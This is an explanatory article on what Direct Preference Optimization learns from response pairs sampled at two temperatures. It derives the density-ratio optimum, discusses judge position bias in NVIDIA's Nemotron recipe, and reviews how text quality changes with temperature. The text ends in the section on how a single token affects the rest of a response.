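# What preference optimization learns from response pairs sampled at different temperatures

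## How are preference pairs made from two sampling temperatures?

Preference optimization trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the model's probability of producing the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers usually do this after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

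Human annotators supplied many of the early comparisons. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, that most popular datasets now contain synthetic preferences, in which one model rates the outputs of others. A single model can also generate both responses in a pair. One easy way to make them differ is to sample them at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

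### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Sampling temperature, written T, is a number that divides the scores before softmax. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, dividing them by T has the same effect as raising each probability p to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1 again:

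q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.9 the probabilities become roughly 0.63, 0.29 and 0.09. At T = 0.3, where the exponent is about 3.33, they become roughly 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002. The ranking stays the same, but the first token goes from 6 times as likely as the third at T = 1 to about 7 times at T = 0.9 and about 390 times at T = 0.3. Because both settings are below 1, even the T = 0.9 response comes from a slightly sharper distribution than the model's own. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At T = 5, the probabilities are about 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27.

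Small differences per token add up over a response. If ten steps in a row had this distribution, the least likely token would appear at least once in about 2% of runs at T = 0.3 and in 59% of runs at T = 0.9. Once it appears, it becomes part of the context for every later token.

As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Greedy decoding is equivalent to this limit. It picks the most likely token at every step, so it gives the same response each time. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most-likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. A top-p of 1.0 drops nothing. If software applies top-p after temperature, the temperature affects how many tokens remain. For example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the first token of the T = 0.3 distribution above, but two tokens of the T = 0.9 distribution.

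### Direct Preference Optimization

Most of the recipes below use their pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from an older procedure in which developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward while keeping the language model close to its starting point. DPO optimizes the same objective with a single classification loss.

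The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. This assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

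Now suppose the score were known. The goal is a model π that earns a high average score without straying far from a reference model π₀, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. A number β sets the price of straying. The best solution has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the score gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the implicit reward, which needs no separate reward model:

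r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The DPO loss for one pair is then

−log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected))

Training increases the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the same ratio under the reference model. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.41 with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the same change lowers it only to about 0.63, so the model must move further from the reference to fit the pair equally well. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards, both probabilities can fall during training, as Lambert points out, provided that the rejected response's falls further.

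Some papers call β a temperature because it divides the score inside an exponential, much as T divides token scores. But T is used when a model generates the responses, while β is used later, when a model trains on them. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of Japanese models, reports sampling at T = 1.0 and then training with β = 0.5.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is reasonable when someone compares two responses on their merits. If the sampling temperature determines the label without any such comparison, DPO still fits a score, because its loss has no term for how the label was assigned. In the ideal case, that score follows a density ratio, which is how much more probable a response is under the process that generates chosen responses than under the one that generates rejected responses.

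### Three ways to build the pairs

In a temperature-labelled pair, the sampling temperature alone determines which response is labelled as chosen. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, built very similar pairs for models that summarise Reddit posts and BBC articles. The chosen summaries came from beam search, a deterministic method that follows several likely partial texts at once (six here) and keeps the most probable. The rejected summaries came from temperature sampling, at T = 5 for GPT-J and T = 1 for Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

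In a side experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-J with greedy summaries as chosen and T = 5 summaries as rejected. Greedy decoding is the limit of low temperature, so these pairs differ only in temperature, unlike pairs made with beam search. The model's AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source text supports a summary, rose from 89.21 to 90.57. But GPT-J's summaries at T = 5 had an AlignScore of only 24.66, so the chosen summary must have been the better one in most pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence about a smaller gap, such as 0.3 against 0.9.

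When the temperature gap is smaller, the label depends on a guess about which setting produces better answers, and that guess can be wrong. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) made a similar guess about prompts. It sampled four responses per question at T = 0.7, two of them with an instruction to be extremely detailed, and assumed the detailed ones would be better. A judge model's scores showed the opposite. For the smaller of the paper's two models, the plain prompt won on 54.2% of questions and the detailed prompt on 19.9%. The paper ended up choosing pairs by score. Similarly, some datasets can assign preferences by always marking the stronger model's response as chosen, as *DCRM* (2025) notes.

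In a judged pair, a person, a reward model or a language model reads both responses and picks one. The responses can still come from different temperatures. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators compare responses from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures to increase diversity, so the model changed along with the temperature. AfterImage, a tool that generates training data from documents, isolates the temperature better. According to its *Generating DPO/RLHF Preference Data*, it samples one response at T = 0.1 and one at T = 0.9 by default, has a judge score each, marks the higher-scoring one as chosen and discards the pair if the scores are too close. Candidates can also differ in other ways besides temperature. The recipe in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) draws five candidates per prompt, two of them from the same 7-billion-parameter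 model at T = 0.7 and T = 1.0, with a slightly different top-p for each.

The remaining method samples several responses at one temperature and ranks them with a scorer. Liu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt at T = 1.0 and had another model rate them, mostly for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. They paired the best response with the worst, and for the helpfulness data kept a pair only if the best scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. They also removed pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Because both responses in a pair are sampled at the same temperature, the preference label cannot reflect a difference in temperature, although the choice of the shared temperature causes other problems.

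### Why use two temperatures?

Temperature-labelled pairs are appealing largely because they need no second model, annotator or judge, only another line in a configuration file. Not needing a judge matters most for small models, which are often poor at judging their own responses. When Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, had Mistral-7B score its own responses out of 5, more than 80% received a 4, so most were tied. They switched to labelling responses by the prompt that produced them, with one prefix asking for an answer worth 10 out of 10 and another asking for an answer worth less. Labelling by temperature also avoids relying on a weak judge.

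People also want to avoid pairs of near-identical responses. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports that below some temperature, which varies between models, repeated samples are largely the same and cannot serve as preference pairs. When Choi and colleagues trained GPT-J to prefer beam-search summaries over greedy ones, its AlignScore fell from 89.21 to 51.96. The two kinds of summary overlapped heavily, with a ROUGE-L score (a measure of shared wording) of 43, compared with 9 between greedy summaries and those sampled at T = 5. The researchers suspect that the similarity confused the model, but they did not test that explanation separately.

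How much variety a second temperature adds seems to depend on the model. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varied the sampling settings of several models and found that temperature notably affected story diversity in only one, an SFT version of the open model OLMo. If that holds more widely, a heavily trained chat model may give rather similar responses at T = 0.3 and T = 0.9, and a judge would have little basis for preferring one.

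### NVIDIA's Nemotron recipe

NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, part of the documentation for its Nemotron models, gives a complete two-temperature recipe. A configuration file registers one model, Nemotron 3 Nano, under two names. The "creative" version samples at T = 0.9 and the "precise" version at T = 0.3. The settings are otherwise the same, with identical prompt wording, a top-p of 1.0 and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

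For each prompt, the creative version writes response A and the precise version writes response B. A third call shows a judge both responses with the question "Which is more helpful and correct?" and accepts only A or B. Software marks the winner as chosen and the loser as rejected, and the resulting file is used for DPO training. The default run produces 100 records.

The creative version, sampled at T = 0.9, also acts as the judge, so each verdict is a random draw. If the model gave B a 60% probability, it would still return A in roughly four runs out of ten. NVIDIA had already trained the model with SFT and two kinds of reinforcement learning, one of them based on a separate reward model, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Because of this training, its responses might vary little with temperature.

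NVIDIA advises users to consider widening the temperature gap if the judge returns many ties or unexpected results. However, the file's output format has no option for a tie, so an undecided judge must still name A or B, and the dataset records that forced choice like any other preference. A wider gap would probably produce more decisive verdicts by making the responses differ more in everything that varies with temperature, whether or not those differences relate to helpfulness and correctness.

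A more serious problem is that the high-temperature response is always in position A and the low-temperature response always in position B. Language models used as judges often favour one position regardless of content. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that this bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Two samples from the same model will often be that close.

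Position bias varies between judges in both size and direction. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples. On 794 of these it picked whichever summary came second both times, and on one it picked whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the second position, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so much less. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. NVIDIA gives no figure for Nemotron 3 Nano as a judge, and these results are not a safe basis for estimating one.

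Suppose the low-temperature response is always in position B. The judge decides half of all pairs on merit, with each temperature winning equally often, and picks position B in the other half. It would then choose the low-temperature response in 75% of pairs, although that response was no better on average. If the judge defaulted to position A instead, it would choose the high-temperature response in 75% of pairs. In both cases, the labels would correlate with temperature, and DPO would train on that pattern as if it were a preference.

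Shuffling the order of the responses would break the link between position and temperature. The judge's bias would still add noise, but it would affect both temperatures equally. The judge prompt in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), written for evaluating models, randomises positions and allows a tie. AfterImage's judge scores each response instead of picking a winner, which should remove most of the problem. If one variation always wins, AfterImage's documentation recommends creating variation another way. When a judge has trouble deciding, NVIDIA recommends a higher temperature.

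Even with a fair judge, the two responses in every pair still differ in T. DPO isn't given the temperatures and adjusts only the probabilities of the words, so it can learn about T only through T's effects on the text. By contrast, *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a model to choose a temperature that suits each context. A small added module picks the temperature, a scorer ranks the resulting responses, and the DPO loss applies to the module's choices of temperature instead of to the words.

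The designer of an ordinary two-temperature dataset wants the model to prefer some quality X, such as correctness or helpfulness, rather than a sampling temperature. Labelling pairs by temperature guarantees that the chosen response came from the preferred temperature, but not that it has more X. If a judge labels the pairs instead, the labels carry information about X only as far as the judge can detect X and ignore everything else. This leaves the question of what a model learns when its designer wants it to prefer X but the data guarantee only a difference in temperature.

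## What would an ideal learner take from these pairs?

An ideal learner can represent any distribution over responses, has unlimited pairs to train on and reaches the exact minimum of the DPO loss. No real model meets these conditions, but the ideal case has an exact solution. For temperature-labelled pairs with one-token responses, the solution is the reference model at a lower temperature. Training therefore improves correctness or helpfulness only as much as lowering the temperature would.

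### The density-ratio theorem

Write π_c(y | x) for the probability that the process behind the chosen responses produces y for prompt x, and π_r(y | x) for the same probability under the process behind the rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. They prove that the following distribution minimises the DPO loss:

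π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · [π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]^(1/β) / Z(x)

The fraction in square brackets is the density ratio. If a response is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, the formula multiplies its reference probability by 2 at β = 1, by 4 at β = 0.5 and by 1,024 at β = 0.1, before Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The theorem does not require the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it also covers labels assigned without comparing the responses.

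A guessing game explains the result. Someone shuffles a pair and hands over the two texts, y₁ and y₂, without the label. Either y₁ came from the chosen process and y₂ from the rejected one, or the reverse. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the first case:

P(y₁ is chosen) = π_c(y₁)π_r(y₂) / [π_c(y₁)π_r(y₂) + π_c(y₂)π_r(y₁)] = σ(D)

where D = log [π_c(y₁) / π_r(y₁)] − log [π_c(y₂) / π_r(y₂)]

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression. No classifier that sees only the two texts can do better. DPO also trains a classifier, which predicts σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)), and the loss is lowest when the predictions match the true probabilities. At that minimum, the implicit reward r̂ must equal the log density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Setting β log (π / π₀) equal to this sum and solving for π gives the theorem.

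Pan and colleagues also show that π* solves a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the log density ratio. For temperature-labelled pairs, this reward measures how much more typical a text is of the chosen temperature than of the rejected one. Correctness affects the reward only by changing how typical the text is of one temperature relative to the other.

### Two temperatures, one token

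Pan and colleagues do not apply their theorem to temperature. The temperature formulas that follow are derived from it, and their numbers are calculated, not measured.

Start with a response that is a single token, and let the reference model generate both members of the pair. If it gives token i the probability p(i) at T = 1, then sampling at T_c produces chosen tokens in proportion to p(i)^(1/T_c), and sampling at T_r produces rejected tokens in proportion to p(i)^(1/T_r). Dividing one by the other leaves p(i) to the power 1/T_c − 1/T_r. The theorem raises this to the power 1/β and multiplies it by p(i), so

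π*(i) ∝ p(i)^k, where k = 1 + (1/T_c − 1/T_r) / β

For positive k, the optimum is therefore the reference model at temperature 1/k. The only property of a token that matters is its original probability. For example, if a wrong answer starts at 0.6 and the right one at 0.3, training with β = 1 to prefer responses sampled at T = 0.3 over those sampled at T = 0.9 raises the odds in favour of the wrong answer from 2 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

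The table shows the optimum for those two temperatures and the three-token distribution used earlier.

| β | Exponent k | Equivalent temperature | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 0.31 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 0.18 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 23.2 | 0.04 | almost 1, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻¹⁸ |

At β = 1 the learner ends up close to the chosen responses' temperature of 0.3, but at β = 0.1 it ends up far below that and is almost greedy. Pan and colleagues note that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, so the bottom row is the more typical case. The learner overshoots because the pairs give the same log density ratio whatever β is, and a model with a smaller β has to move further to fit it.

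If β = 1 and T_r = 1, the exponent becomes 1 + 1/T_c − 1 = 1/T_c, so the learner's temperature exactly matches that of the chosen responses. This special case agrees with a remark by Pan and colleagues that, at β = 1, the optimum equals the chosen distribution when the rejected samples come from the reference model.

A small experiment by Won and colleagues tests the formula, although they designed it for another purpose. They gave a model 32 options with random scores in place of a vocabulary. They sampled the chosen options at T = 1 and the rejected ones after multiplying the scores by 2 − 1/τ, where τ was the temperature they wanted the trained model to have. Multiplying scores by a positive number is equivalent to changing the temperature, so for τ above 0.5 these were temperature-labelled pairs. At β = 1 the formula predicts an exponent of 1/τ, which gives the reference distribution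 at temperature τ. DPO converged on that distribution and matched it better than four competing losses did. The experiment confirms the algebra for a model with one adjustable score per option, which is far simpler than a language model writing whole sentences.

By the same formula, halving the model's temperature from 1 to 0.5 at β = 0.1 requires the reciprocals of the two sampling temperatures to differ by only 0.1. If rejected responses are sampled at T = 0.9, sampling chosen responses at T = 0.83 would be enough. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 is far larger than an ideal learner would need for this.

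Because the formula uses reciprocals, changing the colder temperature has a larger effect than changing the hotter one. The reciprocals of 0.3 and 0.9 differ by 2.22. Raising the hotter temperature from 0.9 to 1.5 increases the difference to 2.67, and no rejected temperature can take it past 3.33. Lowering the colder temperature from 0.3 to 0.1 increases it to 8.89. In a temperature-labelled dataset, the effect of NVIDIA's advice to widen the gap when a judge struggles could therefore depend heavily on which temperature changes. In the limit where the chosen responses are greedy, as in the side experiment by Choi and colleagues, the one-token optimum is greedy decoding at every β.

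Repeated training compounds the effect. Suppose a developer runs a second round in which the newly trained model generates the pairs and serves as the reference. Its probabilities are already p^k, so the second round produces p^(k²). At β = 1, temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9 give exponents of 3.2, 10.4 and 33.5 after one, two and three rounds.

### Reversing the labels

If the T = 0.9 response is instead marked as chosen and the T = 0.3 response as rejected, the exponent becomes 1 − 2.22/β. When β is above 2.22, the exponent lies between 0 and 1 and the optimum is a flatter version of the reference model. At β = 5, for example, it is the reference model at T = 1.8. When β equals 2.22, every token is equally likely. When β is below 2.22, the exponent is negative and the optimum gives the most probability to the tokens that are least likely under the reference model.

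At β = 1, the exponent is −1.22 and the example distribution changes from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to about (0.08, 0.19, 0.73). At β = 0.1, the exponent is −21.2 and the least likely token has almost all the probability. That token may still be a sensible word when there are only three to choose from, but in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the least likely one will usually make no sense.

This outcome is odd because the chosen responses are ordinary. The ideal learner, however, extends the difference between the chosen and rejected responses instead of imitating the chosen ones, and here that difference points toward less likely tokens.

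Swapping the labels flips the sign of every implicit reward, but it doesn't produce the mirror image of the original training, because the reference model multiplies the result in both cases. At β = 1, the exponent on the reference model is 3.22 with the original labels and −1.22 with the swapped ones, each 2.22 away from the reference model's own exponent of 1. Raising the exponent above 1 never changes the ranking of tokens, but lowering it erases the ranking at 0 and reverses it below 0. A designer who guesses wrong about which temperature gives better answers therefore risks a model that reverses the reference model's ranking, not just one that is slightly too random.

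Won and colleagues ran one reversed case, with τ = 4, in which the chosen options came from T = 1 and the rejected ones from the equivalent of T = 0.57. DPO converged on the predicted flatter distribution. The exponent was still positive, at 0.25, because β was 1. With β = 0.1, the formula gives −6.5 for the same pairs.

### Whole responses

A language model applies temperature separately at each token, and this complicates the result for longer responses. At every step, software must rescale the powered probabilities to sum to 1. Let S_T(t) be the total by which it divides at step t:

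S_T(t) = Σⱼ p(j | earlier tokens)^(1/T)

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. If p(y) is that product at T = 1, the log density ratio of the response is

log [π_c(y) / π_r(y)] = (1/T_c − 1/T_r) · log p(y) − Σₜ log [S_c(t) / S_r(t)]

where S_c and S_r are the totals at the chosen and rejected temperatures. The first term rewards responses that the reference model finds likely. The second depends on how many real options the model had along the way. For the example distribution, the totals are 0.20 at T = 0.3 and 0.91 at T = 0.9, so a step with that distribution adds 1.51 to the score, whichever token follows. A step where only one token is possible adds nothing.

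In a one-token response, the totals are the same for every option, so they cancel. Longer responses pass through different contexts with different totals, so the optimum is no longer exactly equivalent to applying a token-level temperature.

Suppose a response begins with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the second token is forced. After B, the second token follows the (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) distribution. Sampling at any temperature keeps the even split between A and B, but the ideal learner shifts it toward B. The response that begins with A is equally common at T = 0.3 and T = 0.9, so its density ratio is 1. B followed by its most likely continuation has a density ratio of 1.45. Under the theorem, this ratio is raised to the tenth power when β = 0.1, which gives about 42. The reference model gives that response a probability of 0.3, against 0.5 for the one beginning with A, but the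 optimum gives it 0.96.

A token that was the only option gives no evidence about temperature. Choosing the most likely token when others were available is evidence of a low temperature, so the learner gives more probability to openings that lead to such choices. The size of this effect depends on β. At β = 1, the split between A and B stays nearly even, with B at 49%. When β = 1 and T_r = 1, the optimal policy samples each token at exactly the temperature used for the chosen responses, whatever the response length.

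The same formula shows how quickly evidence about a text's temperature accumulates. Evidence is measured in nats, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If every step had the example distribution, a token sampled at T = 0.3 would contribute 0.22 nats on average in favour of 0.3 over 0.9. After 20 tokens the evidence would average 4.5 nats, or odds of about 90 to 1. Tokens sampled at T = 0.9 would provide more evidence, averaging 0.41 nats each, because some of them would hardly ever appear at T = 0.3. A classifier that sees both responses would gain about 0.64 nats per pair of tokens, or odds of nearly 600 to 1 after ten tokens from each.

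Real text would give less evidence per token, because a model often assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. But the NVIDIA recipe allows responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and even at a tenth of the example's rate, the evidence would leave little doubt by the end of a long response.

### When a judge assigns the labels

Judged pairs need a different calculation, because the label no longer follows the temperature every time. Suppose the low-temperature response wins with probability p, regardless of what the two texts contain. Let D compare the two texts as before, with the low-temperature distribution in the numerator. The chance that y₁ is the low-temperature response is σ(D), so the probability that the ideal learner has to match is

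P(y₁ is chosen) = pσ(D) + (1 − p)σ(−D)

At p = 1, this is the formula for temperature-labelled pairs. At p = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 for every pair, so the learner has no reason to move from the reference model. For values in between, the probability never exceeds p. If p = 0.7, the log-odds never exceed log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, however obvious the difference in temperature. Without a judge, the log-odds for the example distribution pass 0.85 after two tokens on average.

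A ceiling of 0.85 still allows large changes when β is small. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) show that, at the DPO optimum, the reference model's probability ratio between two responses is multiplied by the odds that the first beats the second, raised to the power 1/β. Odds of 7 to 3 give a factor of 2.3 at β = 1 and about 4,800 at β = 0.1. This limit applies to the whole response, so a factor of 4,800 spread evenly over 100 tokens is only about 1.09 per token.

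The condition "regardless of content" matters here. If a judge reads both texts in shuffled order and has no information about their temperatures, its verdict cannot depend on which temperature produced which text. Let J be the probability that this judge picks y₁. The two terms of the mixture become σ(D)J and σ(−D)J, which add up to J whatever the temperatures are. The low-temperature response may still win 70% of pairs because the judge likes something that is common in low-temperature text, but the ideal learner then learns the judge's preferences rather than the density ratio. The win rate alone cannot show whether the labels depend on temperature itself or on content.

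With fixed positions, as in NVIDIA's recipe, the ideal learner's target depends on the density ratio again. If the judge follows merit in half of all pairs and picks the response in position B in the rest, as in the earlier example, the learner has to match ½J + ½σ(D), so half of the signal is a temperature label. If the two responses are always equal in merit, J is 0.5 and the expression equals the mixture with p = 0.75.

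No single score can reproduce these mixed labels exactly. In the three-token example with p = 0.7, the log-odds are 0.53 for the first token against the second and 0.70 for the second against the third. Under a Bradley–Terry score, the log-odds for the first against the third would be the sum of these, 1.23, but the ceiling limits the actual figure to 0.81. DPO can represent only log-odds that add up in this way, so it can only approximate the labels, and the approximation depends on which pairs appear most often.

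### How sampling affects the optimum

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study judged pairs whose two responses come from the same distribution. They prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every sampling distribution that covers all responses if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Otherwise, the optimum depends on the sampling distribution, even with unlimited data. Their proof does not cover pairs drawn from two temperatures, but the reason behind it applies there too, because the loss still weights each comparison by how often it occurs.

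Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, allow a different sampler for each response in a pair. They assume Bradley–Terry labels and a separate adjustable score for every response. Under these assumptions, the samplers affect how fast training converges but not what it converges to. With uniform sampling, their bound on the error shrinks to 0.588 of its previous value at each step, which leaves about 0.07 after five steps. A mixed scheme, in which some pairs match a response likely to score high with one likely to score low, brings the bound below one in a billion in five steps.

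In the scheme of Shi and colleagues, a preference model picks the winner, so a sampler that favours high-scoring responses can still produce the losing one. In a temperature-labelled pair, the sampling temperature decides which response wins, so changing T_c or T_r changes what an ideal learner converges to.

The choice of loss matters too. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, its optimum is

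π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(w(y) / β)

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. This always depends on the sampling, even when the preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and both beat C 90% of the time. Comparisons with C don't separate A from B. If the sampler produces all three equally often, w(A) exceeds w(B) by 0.067, and at β = 0.1 training roughly doubles A's probability relative to B's. If C makes up only 2% of samples, the gap is 0.098 and the factor is about 2.7. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under IPO, sampling the better responses more often widens the gaps between top responses when preferences have a sufficiently consistent order. For DPO, they prove a weaker result in the same direction, which covers only small changes in the sampling distribution and an average of the gaps.

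If a model's likelier responses also tend to win, lowering both temperatures would shift sampling in this direction. Training on judged pairs could then make the model more concentrated, even though the labels contain no information about temperature. This is an inference from the theorem.

It can also matter when the responses are sampled. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. They show that, for small β, this is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods reached win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on a chat benchmark that corrects for length, up from 12.7% before training.

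For temperature pairs, the approximation implies a different endpoint from the one in the table. With a fixed dataset, a small β pushes the one-token optimum toward greedy decoding. If the rejected responses keep coming from the current model, the difference between chosen and rejected responses shrinks as the model approaches T_c, the temperature of the chosen responses, and training should settle close to T_c.

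Chen and colleagues also examine repeated rounds of training on judged pairs. If each new model becomes the next reference, and the preferences rank all responses strictly and consistently, DPO eventually moves all probability onto the top response. With temperature-labelled pairs, the exponent grows every round and probability collapses in a similar way, but onto the responses that the temperature signal favours, even if no one would rank them first.

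### What the derivation assumes

Independence is the easiest assumption to satisfy. Two separate calls to a model at different temperatures give independent responses to the same prompt. A filter that discards pairs that are too similar or too different in length can break this independence, because whether one response is kept then depends on the other.

The temperature formula also assumes that the reference model generated the pairs. If another model with probabilities q generated them, the one-token optimum is p(i) · q(i)^((1/T_c − 1/T_r)/β), and at small β the tokens most probable under q dominate. Top-p truncation can remove a token at the temperature used for chosen responses but not at the one used for rejected responses. The density ratio for that token is then 0, and the ideal learner never produces it.

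The assumption of unlimited capacity and data is the least realistic. Kim and colleagues observe that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep DPO from reaching its optimum. Pan and colleagues prove that training doesn't change the probability of responses absent from the data, but they assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. A real network shares its parameters across responses, so training on one text changes the probability of many others, including some that appear in no pair.

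Long responses make the shortage of data worse. At the example's rate, two 100-token responses would differ by 64 nats on average, so the ideal learner would almost never misidentify the chosen one. A score half as large would fit almost equally well, as would any other score that ranks the chosen response far ahead in nearly every pair. To single out the true density ratio, a dataset would need to contain the extremely rare pairs in which the low-temperature response looks like the high-temperature one. A dataset of realistic size therefore can't determine which property of low-temperature text the learned score follows.

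## How does low-temperature text differ from high-temperature text?

Several properties of a model's text hardly change while the sampling temperature stays below 1. At higher temperatures, readable text turns into noise, though the threshold varies between models. Training on pairs sampled at 0.3 and 0.9 is therefore different from training on pairs sampled at 0.3 and 1.5, even if the same rule labels both sets.

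### Small effects below T = 1

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at T = 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on questions about documents that software had generated from a database of invented facts. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, a typical model's accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

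T = 0 gave the highest accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. On questions about things that the documents did not contain, the model invented the fewest answers at T = 0 in 42 combinations and at one of the three higher temperatures in the other 48. Roig concludes that setting T to 0 can increase fabrication. But T = 0 was one of four settings, so it would have produced the fewest invented answers in only about 22 combinations if temperature made no difference.

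Temperature has an even smaller effect on facts recalled from memory. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four recent open models answered 1,094 questions at T = 0 and at T = 1. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, which is within chance variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found no systematic difference in style between those two settings.

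Models are more prone to repetition at very low temperatures. In Roig's tests with 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to stop in 14% of its responses at T = 0, compared with 2% at T = 1. Roig attributes these failures to loops. Greedy decoding cannot break a loop once the repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation. With 32,000 tokens, most models almost never failed this way at any temperature.

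### Where text collapses

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at T = 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. Between T = 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. La Rosa then tested three of the models at temperatures up to T = 2.0. The table gives their MMLU-Pro accuracy in per cent.

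| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | T = 1.5 | T = 1.7 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65 | 66 | 58 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63 | 65 | 60 | 24 | 6 | 0 |

Each score is based on only 50 questions with three answers each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse is far larger. The models end up below the 10% expected from random guessing because their responses no longer contain an answer.

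In the six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, while the share that finished with a wrong answer did not rise. One response from Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.3 opens with a sensible plan for an accounting problem and ends in a string of unrelated words, including "sediment", "France" and "yesterday". Only 19 of the model's 150 responses at that temperature ended in the requested form. Of those, 79% were correct, which matches the accuracy of greedy decoding on the same questions. Two other fragile models also came within two points of greedy decoding on the answers they completed, and the remaining three fell 4 to 16 points short.

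Training affects how much a model loses. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, but Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points while Llama-3.1-8B lost 38. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found a similar pattern on arithmetic and variable-tracking tasks. Its instruction-tuned models held steady as the temperature rose, while OLMoE, which did not follow the required format at all, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%.

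### How one token affects the rest

A language model cannot take back an unsuitable token, which stays in the context for the rest of the response.

If each token in a 200-token response has a fixed 1% chance of ruining it, about 13% of responses (0.99²⁰⁰) stay intact. If the chance is 3%, only 0.2% do, which makes intact responses about 60 times rarer.

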